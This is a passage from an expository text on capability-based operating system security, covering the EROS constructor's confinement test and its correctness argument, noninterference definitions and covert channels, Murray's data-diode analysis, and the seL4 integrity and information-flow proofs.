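3. Any other capability is a hole, and the constructor records that it has one.

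When a customer asks, the constructor only has to report whether it has recorded a hole. Shapiro says it can answer in unit time, meaning the time does not grow with the size of the program.

The second rule makes the test recursive. If the calculator uses a currency converter from another company, the converter's constructor has already tested its own capabilities, so the calculator's constructor needs only the one-bit result. KeyKOS instead copied a list of holes from one factory to the next.

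The constructor can compute the result of the confinement test before any customer asks for it, because the result depends only on the capabilities the vendor installed, and sealing the constructor fixes that set. The customer's capabilities and the program's code don't affect the result.

Brian Brunswick, another participant, had thought that EROS would trace every chain of capabilities leading out of a program. Shapiro called this "Close, but not quite." The weak restriction makes such a search unnecessary. Suppose the tax tables fill a tree of 10,000 pages. A search would have to examine every node, and its result would be out of date as soon as the vendor stored a new read-write capability in the tree. With a weak capability for the top node, the constructor doesn't need to look further, because the kernel will weaken any capability the calculator fetches through it, including those the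 vendor adds later.

Testing the calculator once it is running would not work either. Shapiro wrote that testing for confinement after the fact "is not really possible". By then the calculator may already have sent the data somewhere or shared its capabilities with other programs.

### Why EROS dropped the list of exceptions

A KeyKOS customer could accept some holes and reject others by supplying a reference factory for comparison. EROS supports only what Shapiro calls the "absolute confinement" test, which fails if there is a single hole from the vendor. The EROS team left out the comparison partly because people had rarely used it in KeyKOS and the team had found no need for it. They also could not find documented earlier work that would let them implement it without infringing Hardy's patent. By 2005 the patent had expired, and Shapiro said he would add the full check if it ever became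 useful.

A vendor who charges for each tax return might install a capability for its billing program. The EROS constructor would then report a hole to the customer, just as it would if the vendor had installed a capability for its private mailbox. The vendor can instead leave the capability out and ask the customer to supply it. The constructor would then report no holes, and the customer would decide whether to trust the billing program.

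Shapiro thought a list of exceptions had one good use, letting an administrator approve devices such as the local printers. Others could query the list without getting capabilities to the devices on it. He doubted that most users should make such lists, because he expected their judgments about whom to trust to endanger them.

### How EROS used the test

According to Shapiro, most EROS programs did not run the confinement check, but the shell ran it all the time. That was generally enough, because a confined program can only start other programs that are confined along with it, unless somebody gives it more authority. Nearly all EROS programs were confined. Shapiro thought the main benefit was that programmers began to design their programs to pass the check.

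He also proposed a system directory, similar to the Unix directory `/bin`, in which every entry would be a constructor with confined products. A user could give a hostile program read-only access to the whole directory, and the program could run anything it found there without gaining any authority.

Brunswick objected that a constructor gives the new process capabilities that the customer does not have. He compared this to `setuid`, a Unix feature that runs a program with its owner's powers instead of the user's. Shapiro replied that a constructor has no powers except the capabilities it holds, and that the problem with `setuid` is that it gives a program much more authority than the program needs. In the calculator's case, the customer gains what the vendor is selling, the use of a program that can read the vendor's tax tables.

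### Harmless programs that fail

The test is conservative, meaning it rejects some programs that would never leak anything. Suppose the vendor gave the calculator a read-write capability for a log page while testing it. Before release, the vendor deleted the code that wrote to the log but forgot to remove the capability. This calculator is harmless, but the constructor reports a hole.

Shapiro explains why in a message quoted in Inoue (2005). The test is static, so it checks what a program holds, not what it does, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether a program will use a leaky capability. A method that worked for every program would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general.

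Other harmless programs fail for slightly different reasons:

| Capability in the constructor | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capability for the tax tables | Safe | The calculator can change nothing through it |
| Capability for the constructor of a confined currency converter | Safe | Each converter will be confined too |
| Read-write capability for a log that the calculator never uses | Hole | The test ignores the code |
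| Read-only capability, not weak, for a node that contains only numbers | Hole | The vendor could later store a read-write capability in the node |
| Endpoint capability for an exchange-rate service that keeps no records | Hole | The kernel cannot check what the service does with a message |

Honest vendors can usually fix these problems. The owner of the log can build a new constructor without the leftover capability, and the owner of the node can make its capability weak. The exchange-rate service is harder to fix, but the vendor could publish its rates in a page and give the calculator a read-only capability to that page. The calculator could then read each new rate but could not send a request.

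### What Shapiro and Weber set out to prove

The constructor tests capabilities at one moment, but the customer needs a guarantee about everything the calculator might do afterwards. In his 2004 slides, Shapiro left Lampson's *Protection* off a list of the main theoretical results on the subject because "static snapshots reveal very little" about how a changing system will develop.

Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, describe the general form of the problem, called the safety question: given the rules for passing access rights around and a starting arrangement, can a program ever acquire a particular right it did not start with? Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that no algorithm can answer this for every possible set of rules. But Lipton and Snyder found that it can be answered in linear time for the take-grant model, in which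 programs and objects are points on a graph and access rights are labelled arrows between them.

The model's "take" rule resembles fetching a capability from a node. If program S has the right to take from X, and X has some rights over Y, then S can acquire any of those rights over Y. With a weak capability, S can acquire only weak, read-only access to Y. Elkaduwe and colleagues list Shapiro and Weber's paper, *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000), among the works that extended the take-grant model.

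In his own summary, Shapiro says the paper proves that EROS "uses a correct test of confinement". To be correct, the test must above all be sufficient, meaning that a constructor never reports a program as confined when the program could obtain an overt channel to the outside.

Shapiro's slides and messages describe the rules of EROS in enough detail to show why this should hold. The definitions and induction below are based on a simplified form of those accounts, not on the formal model in the 2000 paper.

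### What the calculator can ever read or change

A simple model of EROS has processes, pages that contain data, and nodes that contain capabilities. A process can read or write a page, fetch or store a capability, send a message, create an object from a space bank, ask a constructor for a new process, or discard a capability. Each operation except the last requires a suitable capability.

Let S be the calculator together with everything it creates. Two sets describe what S could do:

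- R(S) contains every object that S could read in some possible future.
- M(S) contains every object that S could change in some possible future. Sending a message to a process counts as changing it.

A possible future is any sequence of operations that the system permits its programs to perform. The definitions therefore don't depend on the calculator's code.

Let A be the set of objects that S could change through capabilities the customer authorises, including any further capabilities it obtains through them. The confinement requirement is then

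M(S) ⊆ S ∪ A.

This means the calculator can change only its own objects and those the customer has allowed it to affect. The requirement does not limit R(S), because reading the vendor's tax tables brings data in without letting any out.

A leak can pass through several programs. In an example from Elkaduwe and colleagues, one program writes to a second, which writes to a third, so the first can send data to the third without direct access to it. But any such chain from S must begin with S changing something outside itself, so a limit on M(S) also covers indirect leaks.

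### Why the test is sufficient

The claim is that the requirement holds whenever the constructor reports no holes. The proof is an induction showing that every capability in S always belongs to one of four kinds:

- Read-only: it is transitively read-only or void.
- Internal: it is for an object in S.
- Constructor: it is for a constructor whose products are confined.
- Authorised: the customer supplied it, or S obtained it through one that the customer supplied.

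This is true when the calculator starts. The capabilities the vendor supplied passed the test, so they are either read-only or for confined constructors. The calculator's other capabilities came from the customer or are for its own new storage. The customer also holds the only outside capability for the calculator, so the vendor cannot send it a message.

Now suppose the claim is true after some number of operations. The next operation can add a capability to S in only a few ways:

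| Operation | What S obtains | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch through a weak capability | A weak, read-only capability or a void one | Read-only |
| Fetch from a node in S | A capability that was already in S | Unchanged |
| Create an object from the customer's space bank | A capability for the new object | Internal |
| Ask a confined constructor for a new process | A capability for a process whose own capabilities passed the test or came from S | Internal |
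| Use an authorised capability, or receive a message from outside | Whatever the other party sends | Authorised |

A message from outside counts as authorised because its sender must have got a capability for S from the customer, or from S through a capability that the customer authorised. Storing a capability in S or passing it within S does not change its kind, and discarding one adds nothing. Each operation therefore preserves the claim, so it holds after every operation.

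The confinement requirement follows. The calculator cannot change anything through a read-only capability. It can change only S through an internal capability, and only S or A through an authorised one. Asking a constructor for a new process adds to S. The argument assumes that the constructor, which is trusted code, records nothing about the request where the vendor could find it.

The fetch through a weak capability is the step that EROS's rule was designed for. Suppose a node called T contains a read-write capability for page P, which the vendor uses to update the tax tables. The calculator has a weak, read-only capability for T:

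1. The calculator asks the kernel to fetch the capability for P.
2. The kernel finds the stored capability, with its rights to read and write.
3. Because the calculator asked through a weak capability, the kernel gives it a new capability for P that is weak and read-only. The original stays in T.
4. If the calculator tries to write the customer's income to P, the kernel refuses.

The vendor can still update the page, and the calculator can read it. P therefore belongs to R(S) but not to M(S). If the calculator's capability for T had been read-only but not weak, P would have belonged to M(S) from the start, even if the calculator never fetched the capability for P.

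### From the model to the running system

A proof about a model applies to a real computer only if the computer behaves like the model. Suppose the kernel weakens capabilities correctly everywhere except in one rarely used operation. The theorem would still be true, but the calculator could leak the income records through that operation. An error in the constructor's own code could also allow a leak.

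Shapiro's accounts of how far EROS had closed this gap are hard to reconcile. In his February 2004 slides, he wrote that the confinement mechanism is verified and that the implementation "is not (and won't be)". In October 2005, he wrote that the algorithm had been proved correct and that "a fairly serious model checking effort on the real code" had confirmed that the code satisfied the formal model.

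The model checking was probably the work described in *Using Build-Integrated Static Checking to Preserve Correctness Invariants* (Chen and Shapiro, 2004). Chen and Shapiro expressed several of the kernel's design rules as finite state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states, and used the tool MOPS to check the code against them. For example, one EROS rule was that the kernel could change security information only once the operation was certain to succeed. An automaton for a rule like this might have one state for "still checking" and another for "certain to succeed", and report an error if the kernel made the change while still checking.

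Such checks can find serious mistakes, but Chen and Shapiro describe the rules they checked as "selected", so a kernel could follow all of them and still differ from the model elsewhere. The 2005 message therefore seems to overstate what the checking had established. The title of an August 2004 presentation by Shapiro, Northup and colleagues, *Toward a Verified, Secure, General-Purpose Microkernel*, suggests that a fully verified kernel was still some way off.

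The EROS proof was probably also done by hand, since Elkaduwe and colleagues believed theirs was the first machine-checked proof of a take-grant model. Later work on the seL4 kernel connected proofs of this kind to the kernel's code.

Shapiro admitted that EROS might have bugs. He argued that it was still better off than POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, because EROS had a definition of correct behaviour that its code could meet or fail to meet.

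The induction also needs a safe starting point. Like KeyKOS, EROS resumed from a saved state after a restart, so the customer might be relying on a state that began years earlier. Shapiro's slides divide the argument into showing that each operation preserves correctness and separately checking the original state. Someone has to do that check by examining the trusted programs and seeing which capabilities every other program could reach.

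### Authorised capabilities and timing

The theorem does not restrict what the customer may authorize. If the customer gives the calculator a capability for a logging program that forwards its logs to the vendor, the calculator can send the income records there without violating the confinement requirement. The logging program belongs to A, and the constructor should not have reported a hole.

The proof also does not cover timing. Shapiro says that restrictions on capabilities apply only to overt actions, while covert channels come from how an operating system divides its resources between programs. The model has no processor load and no clock, so a calculator can signal by being busy or idle without changing any object in the model. The proof therefore does not establish noninterference, the stricter property that nothing the calculator does affects what the vendor can observe.

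In another message, which Brunswick (2005) quotes, Shapiro concluded that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely, but that authority can be confined. A calculator that can signal one bit per second can send the vendor the customer's income, but it cannot send a capability, because no operation in EROS lets the vendor's program turn bits into a capability. The calculator could still act as a proxy, using its own capabilities on the vendor's behalf and signalling the results, but only until the customer shuts it down.

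This protection fails on systems where capabilities are only secret numbers. At one bit per second, the calculator could send a 128-bit number to the vendor in just over two minutes, and the vendor could keep using the number after the calculator stopped.

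## Two meanings of confinement: bounded authority and noninterference

Shapiro uses "confine" in two senses in claiming that a system can confine authority but not data. A program's authority is confined if there is a fixed limit on what the program can ever hold or change. Its data is confined if nothing the program does affects what outsiders can observe. A tax calculator, for example, can meet either standard without meeting the other.

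The first property is called authority confinement. It can limit which capabilities the program can ever hold or, as in the EROS requirement, which objects it can ever change.

### Deleting the calculator's actions

Goguen and Meseguer introduced the second property, noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) restates it for a machine that starts in a state s₀ and performs one action at a time. Each action belongs to one party, may change the state, and returns an output to that party. A policy lists which parties may influence which others. In the tax example, the vendor may influence the calculator by updating the tax tables, but the calculator may not influence the vendor.

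Let α be a sequence of actions. Then purge(α, v) is the sequence that remains after deleting every action by a party that may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every further action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after performing α, and dom(a) is the party that performs a. Rushby describes the action a as an experiment. The party performs it and tries to work out from the output whether the deleted actions happened.

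Fraser's file lock fails this test in three actions:

1. The vendor's program writes a new rate into the tax table and closes it.
2. The calculator opens the table to read it.
3. The vendor's program tries to open the table again.

Actions 1 and 2 make up α, and action 3 is a. Purging α for the vendor deletes action 2. The vendor's program finds the table locked in the full run but opens it in the purged run. Because the outputs differ, the calculator has interfered with the vendor. If the kernel instead copies the table for the calculator, as Lampson proposed, action 3 succeeds in both runs.

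Nobody can test every sequence this way, so Rushby uses an "unwinding theorem" that replaces the formula with conditions on single actions. The analyst first groups together the states that look the same to the vendor, and then checks three things:

- The vendor's actions give the same output in any two states that look the same to the vendor.
- If two states look the same to the vendor, they still do after the same action in each.
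- The calculator's actions never change how the state looks to the vendor.

The file lock breaks the third condition, because opening the table takes the machine from a state in which the vendor can open the table to one in which the vendor cannot.

### Programs that pass one test and fail the other

Suppose the customer's bound allows the calculator to change only its own memory and the finished return. Four versions of the calculator cover the possible combinations, assuming they share nothing else with the vendor:

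| What the calculator does | Stays within the authority bound? | Satisfies noninterference? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the tax table, and the kernel hides the lock | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the tax table, and the vendor can detect the lock | Yes | No |
| Can write to the vendor's status page, but only ever writes 0 over a 0 | No | Yes |
| Can write to the vendor's status page, and writes the income there | No | No |

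The second version has only a read capability for the table, so it passes an authority test. The third version leaks nothing but fails the test because it holds a capability to change something outside the bound.

The third case depends on the page already containing a 0. If it contained a 1, deleting the calculator's write would leave the 1 in place, and the vendor's next read would return 1 instead of 0. The calculator would then fail the purge formula, although the vendor would learn only that the calculator had run. An analyst who cares only about the income records could instead check whether the vendor sees the same thing in two runs with different records. A calculator that always writes its 0 at the same point passes that test whatever the page contained before.

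The case also depends on the model including the calculator's code. If the model lets the calculator write any number, some sequence of actions will write the income. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean calls the treatment of causes in such models "very tricky" and concludes that programs have to count as explicit inputs to the system.

### Where the two properties meet

Access rules can guarantee noninterference under certain conditions. Rushby's main rule is that if one party can alter an object that another can observe, the policy must allow the first to influence the second. In the tax example, the calculator must not be able to alter anything that the vendor can observe. The kernel must also enforce the rules, so that the values a party sees and writes depend only on objects it may observe.

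An authority test misses the file lock because the lock is not on the test's list of objects. The calculator can alter the lock and the vendor can observe it, so a complete list would reveal a violation. Rushby finds the same fault in the Bell and La Padula model, the source of the \*-property. That model does not treat the kernel's own access tables as objects, and two operations in its Multics version allow leaks.

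A bound on what the calculator can change therefore gives noninterference only if the list of objects includes everything the kernel stores. Even then, the result does not cover timing unless the model includes a clock.

### Using a capability for someone else

Proxying is using a capability on another program's behalf without handing it over. Suppose the calculator has a capability for the customer's old tax returns and can exchange bits with the vendor's program through file locks. The vendor's program signals a year, and the calculator opens that year's return and signals the income back. The vendor never holds the capability but gets much of the benefit of having it. If the capability also allowed writing, the vendor could dictate changes to the returns.

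The two-way path lets the vendor both give instructions and see the results. If bits can travel only outward, the calculator has to follow a plan the vendor wrote into its code beforehand, while an inward path alone lets the vendor order changes but not see what happened.

Proxying also qualifies the claim that authority can be confined absolutely. No capability crosses the covert channel, but proxying lets the vendor affect objects that it has no capability for. Likewise, the calculator could signal the vendor's program to change something outside the calculator's own bound. The absolute claim still holds under Miller and Shapiro's definition of authority, which counts only effects that programs achieve through overt means.

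Shapiro points out that killing the calculator ends the vendor's access. The vendor keeps whatever it has already received, but it cannot read the tax return the customer files next year.

Programmers also deliberately use proxies, such as the forwarder that a customer can switch off. In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray combines such a forwarder with a second one that passes on only read requests, so that a builder can read an architect's blueprint file but not change it.

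Switching off a forwarder may not take effect immediately. Murray (2010), in *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns*, examined a "membrane", which puts a forwarder around every capability that passes through it. When programs run at the same time, a forwarder can check the switch just before the owner turns it off and pass on a message just after. Murray showed that a forwarder can pass on at most one such message.

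### Theft and disclosure

Shapiro thinks that confining authority is enough to stop viruses and hostile plug-ins. He argues that covert channels let a program disclose information but not steal it. To steal a file, a program needs a capability for reading it, and a covert channel doesn't supply one. For example, a hostile game with no capability for the user's mail cannot read it, however quickly the game can signal to its author. Shapiro adds that system designers can reduce the sources of covert channels without altering the programs, so covert channels can be tackled separately from authority.

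Brian Brunswick, who was questioning Shapiro about EROS, doubted that the distinction was useful when programs have bugs such as buffer overflows. These bugs let an attacker's input overwrite part of a program's memory. The attacker can sometimes take control of the program this way, and might then make a non-malicious mail program disclose the mail. Shapiro shared the concern but said better programming tools could make such bugs much less likely.

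Lampson instead wanted to stop a service from leaking data it already has. The customer gives the tax calculator the income records, so the only danger is that it will disclose them. Shapiro's argument shows that the customer's mail and photographs are safe from the calculator, but not that the income records are.

Confining authority still helps protect those records, because the calculator can then leak them only through covert channels, not over a network connection. But even a slow channel can carry a short secret like the customer's income. Shapiro's standard is therefore reasonable for a plug-in that handles nothing secret, though it is too weak for the program Lampson had in mind.

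### Outputs that the customer permits

Noninterference has the opposite problem, because it forbids leaks that the customer has agreed to. Suppose the calculator reports the number of employers to a trusted billing program, which charges $20 plus $5 for each employer and sends the bill to the vendor. The calculator has influenced what the vendor sees, so the system fails the purge formula. Allowing the calculator to influence the vendor directly would let the system pass, but would also permit every other leak.

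The customer wants a policy that lets the calculator influence the billing program, and the billing program influence the vendor, but does not let the calculator influence the vendor directly. Such a policy is intransitive, because permission for the two steps does not imply permission for the direct one. Rushby says that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to handle these policies was incorrect, and that Haigh and Young gave the first really satisfactory definition.

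Their definition deletes fewer actions. Rushby writes the new function as ipurge, and it keeps an action if a chain of permitted influences, carried by later actions, leads from it to the observer. The security formula is otherwise the same. Consider this sequence:

1. The calculator reports two employers to the billing program.
2. The billing program issues a bill for $30.
3. The calculator opens the tax table.

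The ordinary purge deletes actions 1 and 3. With no employers reported, the bill would be $20 instead of $30, so the system fails. The new function keeps action 1, because the billing program acts after it, and deletes only action 3. The bill is then $30 in both runs, so it no longer counts as a violation. But the vendor's program can open the tax table only in the run without action 3, so the file lock still counts as a violation.

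This controls the route information takes, but not how much gets through. This would also allow a billing program that copied the whole tax return onto the invoice. Rushby says that specifying what the programs in the middle must do is a separate problem. The customer still needs something like Lampson's restrictions on the form of bills.

### Specifications that leave a choice open

A specification can also satisfy noninterference while an implementation that follows it leaks information. Suppose the specification lets the kernel put a new file in any free block on the disk. The vendor's program might get any free block whatever the calculator does, so it learns nothing from the block number. A kernel that picks the free block nearest the disk arm to save time still follows the specification, but the calculator can now move the arm, and the vendor can learn the arm's position from the block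 number.

Filling in choices that a specification leaves open is called refinement, and Murray calls this problem the refinement paradox. The paradox affects many standard definitions of noninterference for nondeterministic systems, which can respond to the same actions in more than one way. Splitting a component into smaller ones is a different kind of refinement and causes less trouble. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) shows that several definitions of noninterference still hold after such a split.

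Requiring noninterference for every way of filling in the choices is one remedy for the paradox, but Murray found it too strict for capability systems that contain untrusted programs. The model leaves the behaviour of those programs open. One way of filling it in has the vendor's program act differently depending on what the calculator does privately, even though no message passes between them, and no arrangement of capabilities could prevent this.

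Murray therefore assumes that objects can influence each other directly only by exchanging messages. Each object must then behave the same way whenever it has taken part in the same exchanges. The test covers every way of making the choices that meets this condition. The assumption makes the analysis workable, but it leaves out direct influence through the processor or the disk.

### Murray's one-way channel

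Murray applied this test to the data diode in Miller's *Robust Composition*. A data diode is a one-way channel, which Miller and Shapiro built from two functions. In the tax example, the vendor's program could send new tax rates through the diode's write entry point, and the calculator could receive them through the read entry point.

Murray modelled the diode in CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that run at the same time, and checked the model with an automatic tool called FDR. In the model, the programs on either side of the diode could do anything their capabilities allowed. The diode passed the first test, for overt leaks, because no message could carry secret data to the program on the vendor's side.

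The original diode failed the noninterference test because it could handle only one request at a time. While it was answering the calculator, it refused a write from the vendor's program, so the calculator could signal a bit by reading or not reading. Murray cautiously assumed that the vendor's program could detect these refusals, but notes that it might not detect them on a system that makes a sender wait until the receiver is ready. The original diode passes a weaker test that ignores refusals.

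The repaired design puts a separate forwarder in front of each entry point, so the vendor's program can send its message to the writing forwarder even while the diode is busy with the calculator. This design passed, and Murray then proved that four checks were enough to extend the result to any number of programs on each side and any set of data values. The largest check examined about 6.3 million pairs of states and took less than four minutes on a desktop computer.

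The forwarders remove the refusal but may not remove the delay, because the writing forwarder still has to wait for the diode before it can reply. A vendor's program with a clock might measure that wait. Murray's method does not cover programs that share a clock, and Murray leaves such timing channels to future work.

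## What has been proved about seL4

Murray's checks of the data diode and the proof for EROS apply to models, and a kernel with a programming error may not behave like its model. Researchers have closed most of this gap for a kernel called seL4 by proving authority confinement and a form of noninterference for its C code.

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides only a few basic services and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to ordinary programs. Its name stands for "secure embedded L4", after an older family of microkernels. Elkaduwe and colleagues name KeyKOS and EROS among its inspirations. Like KeyKOS, it keeps each program's capabilities in tables that only the kernel can change.

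Programs also need capabilities to use memory. A customer might give the tax calculator a capability for ten megabytes of unused memory. The calculator can turn this memory into pages, capability tables and other objects, but it can never use more than ten megabytes, including the records that the kernel keeps for it. The kernel has no common pool for such records, so the calculator cannot signal by filling one, as a program on Secure Xenix could.

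### Carrying a theorem from specification to code

In July 2009, the seL4 team finished proving that the kernel's C code follows its specification. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The specification describes in formal logic what the kernel should do when a program makes a system call or an interrupt arrives. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step.

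The proof establishes a relation called refinement. Code C refines specification A if, for every starting state s and every sequence of events e,

execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e).

Here execution(C, s, e) is the set of states that C can reach from s when the events e happen. The formula therefore requires the code to do only what the specification allows. If no execution of the specification lets the calculator change the vendor's mailbox, then no execution of the code does either.

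EROS had no refinement proof. Such a proof would fail if even one operation did not weaken a capability as specified. But refinement does not show that the specification is secure. Code that correctly implements a specification may leak if the specification permits it, so security needs its own proof.

### The 2008 protection model

Elkaduwe and colleagues took the first step towards a security proof in 2008, with a simplified model of how seL4 programs pass capabilities to each other. Their model adapts the take-grant model by dropping the "take" rule. A program can give another program a capability only if it holds a capability for the recipient with the Grant right.

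Their main theorem is similar to the rule that only connectivity begets connectivity. Two programs count as connected if either holds a Grant capability for the other. If no chain of such connections joins two groups of programs, no sequence of operations can pass a capability from one group to the other. The machine-checked proof took about 2,000 lines of Isabelle.

The 2008 work only sketched how to link this model to the kernel. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues report in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) that two later attempts to prove that seL4 refines a take-grant model ran into difficulties. A single seL4 system call can correspond to several take-grant steps, and partway through the call a capability that the next step needs may have moved or disappeared. Sewell and colleagues instead compared the kernel with a graph that does not change during a call.

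### The labelled policy graph

A running seL4 system can easily contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities. To make the analysis manageable, each object gets a label, such as "calculator" or "vendor", and a graph shows what each label may do to the others. Programs may hold less authority than this graph, called the policy, allows, but never more.

The arrows in the graph use seven kinds of authority. Several concern endpoints, the kernel objects through which programs exchange messages.

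| Authority | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Read | Reading memory |
| Write | Changing memory |
| Send | Sending messages through an endpoint |
| Receive | Receiving messages from an endpoint |
| Reset | Removing a program that is waiting at an endpoint |
| Grant | Sending capabilities along with messages |
| Everything | Any other power, which the proof treats as complete control |

Sewell and colleagues deliberately kept the last kind crude. They observed that programs that don't trust each other rarely share anything except endpoints and memory, so they saw little need to distinguish the other powers.

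In the tax example, the calculator might have Read authority over the income records and the tax tables, and Write authority over the finished return. The vendor's program would have Write authority over the tax tables and none over the calculator or the return.

The theorems apply only if the policy is well-formed for the program that is running, which the proof calls the subject. Sewell and colleagues set four conditions:

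- The subject has Everything authority over no label except its own.
- The subject has every kind of authority over its own label.
- If one label can send capabilities through an endpoint and another can receive from it, each has Everything authority over the other.
- If an interrupt can send a message to an endpoint, the subject can send to that endpoint too.

The last condition arises because an interrupt can arrive while any program is running, and in the proof, whatever the kernel then does counts as an action of that program.

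### Why the Grant right is restricted

Together, the conditions on Everything and Grant require programs that send each other capabilities to share a label, so the theorems don't separate those programs from each other.

The risk behind this rule is that the sender of a capability can change something that belongs to the receiver. Sending a capability puts it into the receiver's table and gives the sender the power to take it away later.

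Receiving a capability causes a different problem. Suppose the customer's program is waiting to send the calculator a capability, and the calculator makes a system call to receive it. The capability arrives during the calculator's call, so the calculator seems to have given itself new authority. The authority came from the customer's program, but the proof attributes each call to only one subject.

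Sewell and colleagues think a more complicated theorem could relax the rule. They see no strong reason to forbid a trusted program from granting capabilities to an untrusted one within the policy's limits, but they found this hard to state precisely and had not yet needed such a theorem. The existing theorems therefore do not cover a customer who passes capabilities to the calculator in messages, as an EROS customer could. A trusted program can instead put the capabilities directly into the calculator's table, but someone then has to check that program's code.

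### Integrity and authority confinement

Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about every call to the kernel. Both assume that the policy is well-formed for the subject and that all the authority in the system lies within the policy when the call begins.

*Authority confinement:* all the authority in the system still lies within the policy when the call ends.

*Integrity:* everything that changed during the call is something the policy allows the subject to change.

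In the first theorem, authority includes more than capabilities. For example, a program that is waiting to send a message has authority to finish sending it, because the kernel does not check the capability again. If the proof covered only capabilities, a program could use authority that the policy did not account for.

Both results also hold for sequences of calls, because each call ends in a state where the theorems apply again, and a series of calls that each make only permitted changes makes only permitted changes overall. The calculator can therefore change only its own objects, the return and anything else the policy allows, however long it runs and whatever its code does. This resembles the confinement requirement for EROS, but refinement makes it a theorem about seL4's C code.

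Integrity limits what the calculator can change, but it does not prevent every leak of the customer's income to the vendor. For example, the result of a system call by the vendor's program might depend on the calculator's private state. Sewell and colleagues left confidentiality, the protection against such leaks, to later work.

### A router with one trusted component

Sewell and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a device that connects a user's terminal to one of two networks, A and B, which hold data at different levels of secrecy. The device must not let information pass between A and B. It has four software components:

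| Component | Job | Is the policy well-formed for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Keeps time | Yes |
| Controller | Takes the user's request to switch networks | Yes |
| Router | Carries data between the terminal and one network | Yes |
| Router manager | Replaces the router and connects the new one to the chosen network | No |

The router is a copy of Linux, which has millions of lines of code that nobody expects to verify. The proved limits on the router still apply, because they hold for any code it might run. When the user switches networks, the manager destroys the router and starts a new one. The old router therefore cannot keep data from network A and release it on B, much as Lampson intended with his rule of memorylessness.

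The manager has complete control over the router and access to every network, so the theorems don't apply while it runs. Someone has to verify its code separately, which is feasible because it is small. Once the manager finishes, the theorems apply again under a policy that describes the new connections. If a bug made the manager connect one router to both networks, the kernel would enforce that arrangement too.

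A program that starts tax calculators for customers would be in the manager's position. The calculator could remain untrusted, but somebody would have to verify that the program starting it never connects it to the vendor's mailbox.

### What the 2013 proof adds

Two years later, *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, added a proof of confidentiality for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. Murray, the lead author, also analysed the data diode.

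The proof divides the system into partitions, each containing some programs and the kernel objects they use. It derives an information-flow policy from the access policy. Roughly, one partition may influence another if it can change anything that the other can read or learn about through a system call. In the tax example, the vendor may influence the calculator through the tax tables, but the calculator may not influence the vendor.

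The property they proved is a form of noninterference called nonleakage. Let sources(n, s, p) be the partitions that the policy allows to influence partition p, directly or through others, during the next n steps from state s. It always includes p itself. For all reachable states s and t, every partition p and every n:

If s and t agree on the scheduler and on every partition in sources(n, s, p), they still agree on p after n steps.

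Suppose s and t differ only in the customer's income, which is $40,000 in s and $140,000 in t. The policy does not allow the customer or the calculator to influence the vendor, so neither is among the vendor's sources. The vendor's partition must therefore be identical in both runs after any number of steps.

Unlike the purge formula, nonleakage keeps the calculator's actions in both runs. Murray and colleagues chose it because seL4 gives each partition turns of fixed length in a fixed order. Every partition may know this schedule, so there is no point in hiding from the vendor that the calculator had a turn. The proof shows instead that the vendor cannot learn what the calculator did during that turn.

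The team proved the property one step at a time. When the running partition may not influence p, the 2011 integrity theorem shows that p does not change. The harder cases involve permitted communication. For example, when the vendor's program sends a one-way message to the calculator, the kernel must check whether a program is waiting to receive it. The team had to prove that the vendor's side looks the same afterwards in either case.

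To avoid the refinement paradox, Murray and colleagues used a definition that lets the specification leave a choice open only where no program can see the result. During the proof, they found several places where the specification had left open a choice whose result programs could see. They rewrote the specification to define exactly how the kernel makes those choices, and then had to repair the earlier proofs to match.

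### Restrictions on the configuration

The theorem holds only for systems that avoid certain kernel features between partitions. Each of these features could have given the calculator a way to signal to the vendor:

| Feature | Possible signal | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling by priority across the whole system | The calculator is ready to run or not, which affects when the vendor's program runs | Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, with priorities only inside each partition |
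| Synchronous messages, which make the sender wait for the receiver | The calculator receives a message or keeps the vendor waiting | One-way links use shared memory or messages that never make the sender wait |
| Deleting an object along with its last capability | The calculator keeps or deletes a capability for something the vendor also uses | A spare copy of each shared capability stays where no partition can reach it |
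| Interrupts from devices | The kernel does not keep one partition's interrupts separate from another's | Only the timer can interrupt, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices |

The deletion channel surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The spare copies close it, but they also prevent anyone from removing a link between partitions once the system is running, so the vendor's link for updating tax tables would stay open until the machine restarts.

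The initial program, which has complete authority when the machine starts, creates the partitions and the links between them. It must then destroy itself before the theorem applies. From that point the policy must be well-formed for every program, so the theorem does not cover a system like the router, whose manager keeps its special powers. An EROS customer could create a confined calculator at any time, but under the 2013 theorem someone must set aside a partition for it in advance. Inside its partition, the calculator can still create programs, pass capabilities and allocate memory freely.

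Within these limits, the proof covers every storage channel in the kernel's specification, including memory, processor registers and the kernel's own records. It also covers a page of memory that the kernel reuses for whichever program is running, and shows that nothing from the calculator remains there when the vendor's turn begins.

The proof does not cover a leak through a service outside the kernel. seL4 has no file locks, but a file server running on it might. If the calculator and the vendor's program both exchange requests and replies with that server, the policy must let the calculator influence the server and the server influence the vendor. The policy would then permit Fraser's leak, and the customer would have to trust the file server to prevent it.

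### The 2026 proofs for 64-bit Arm

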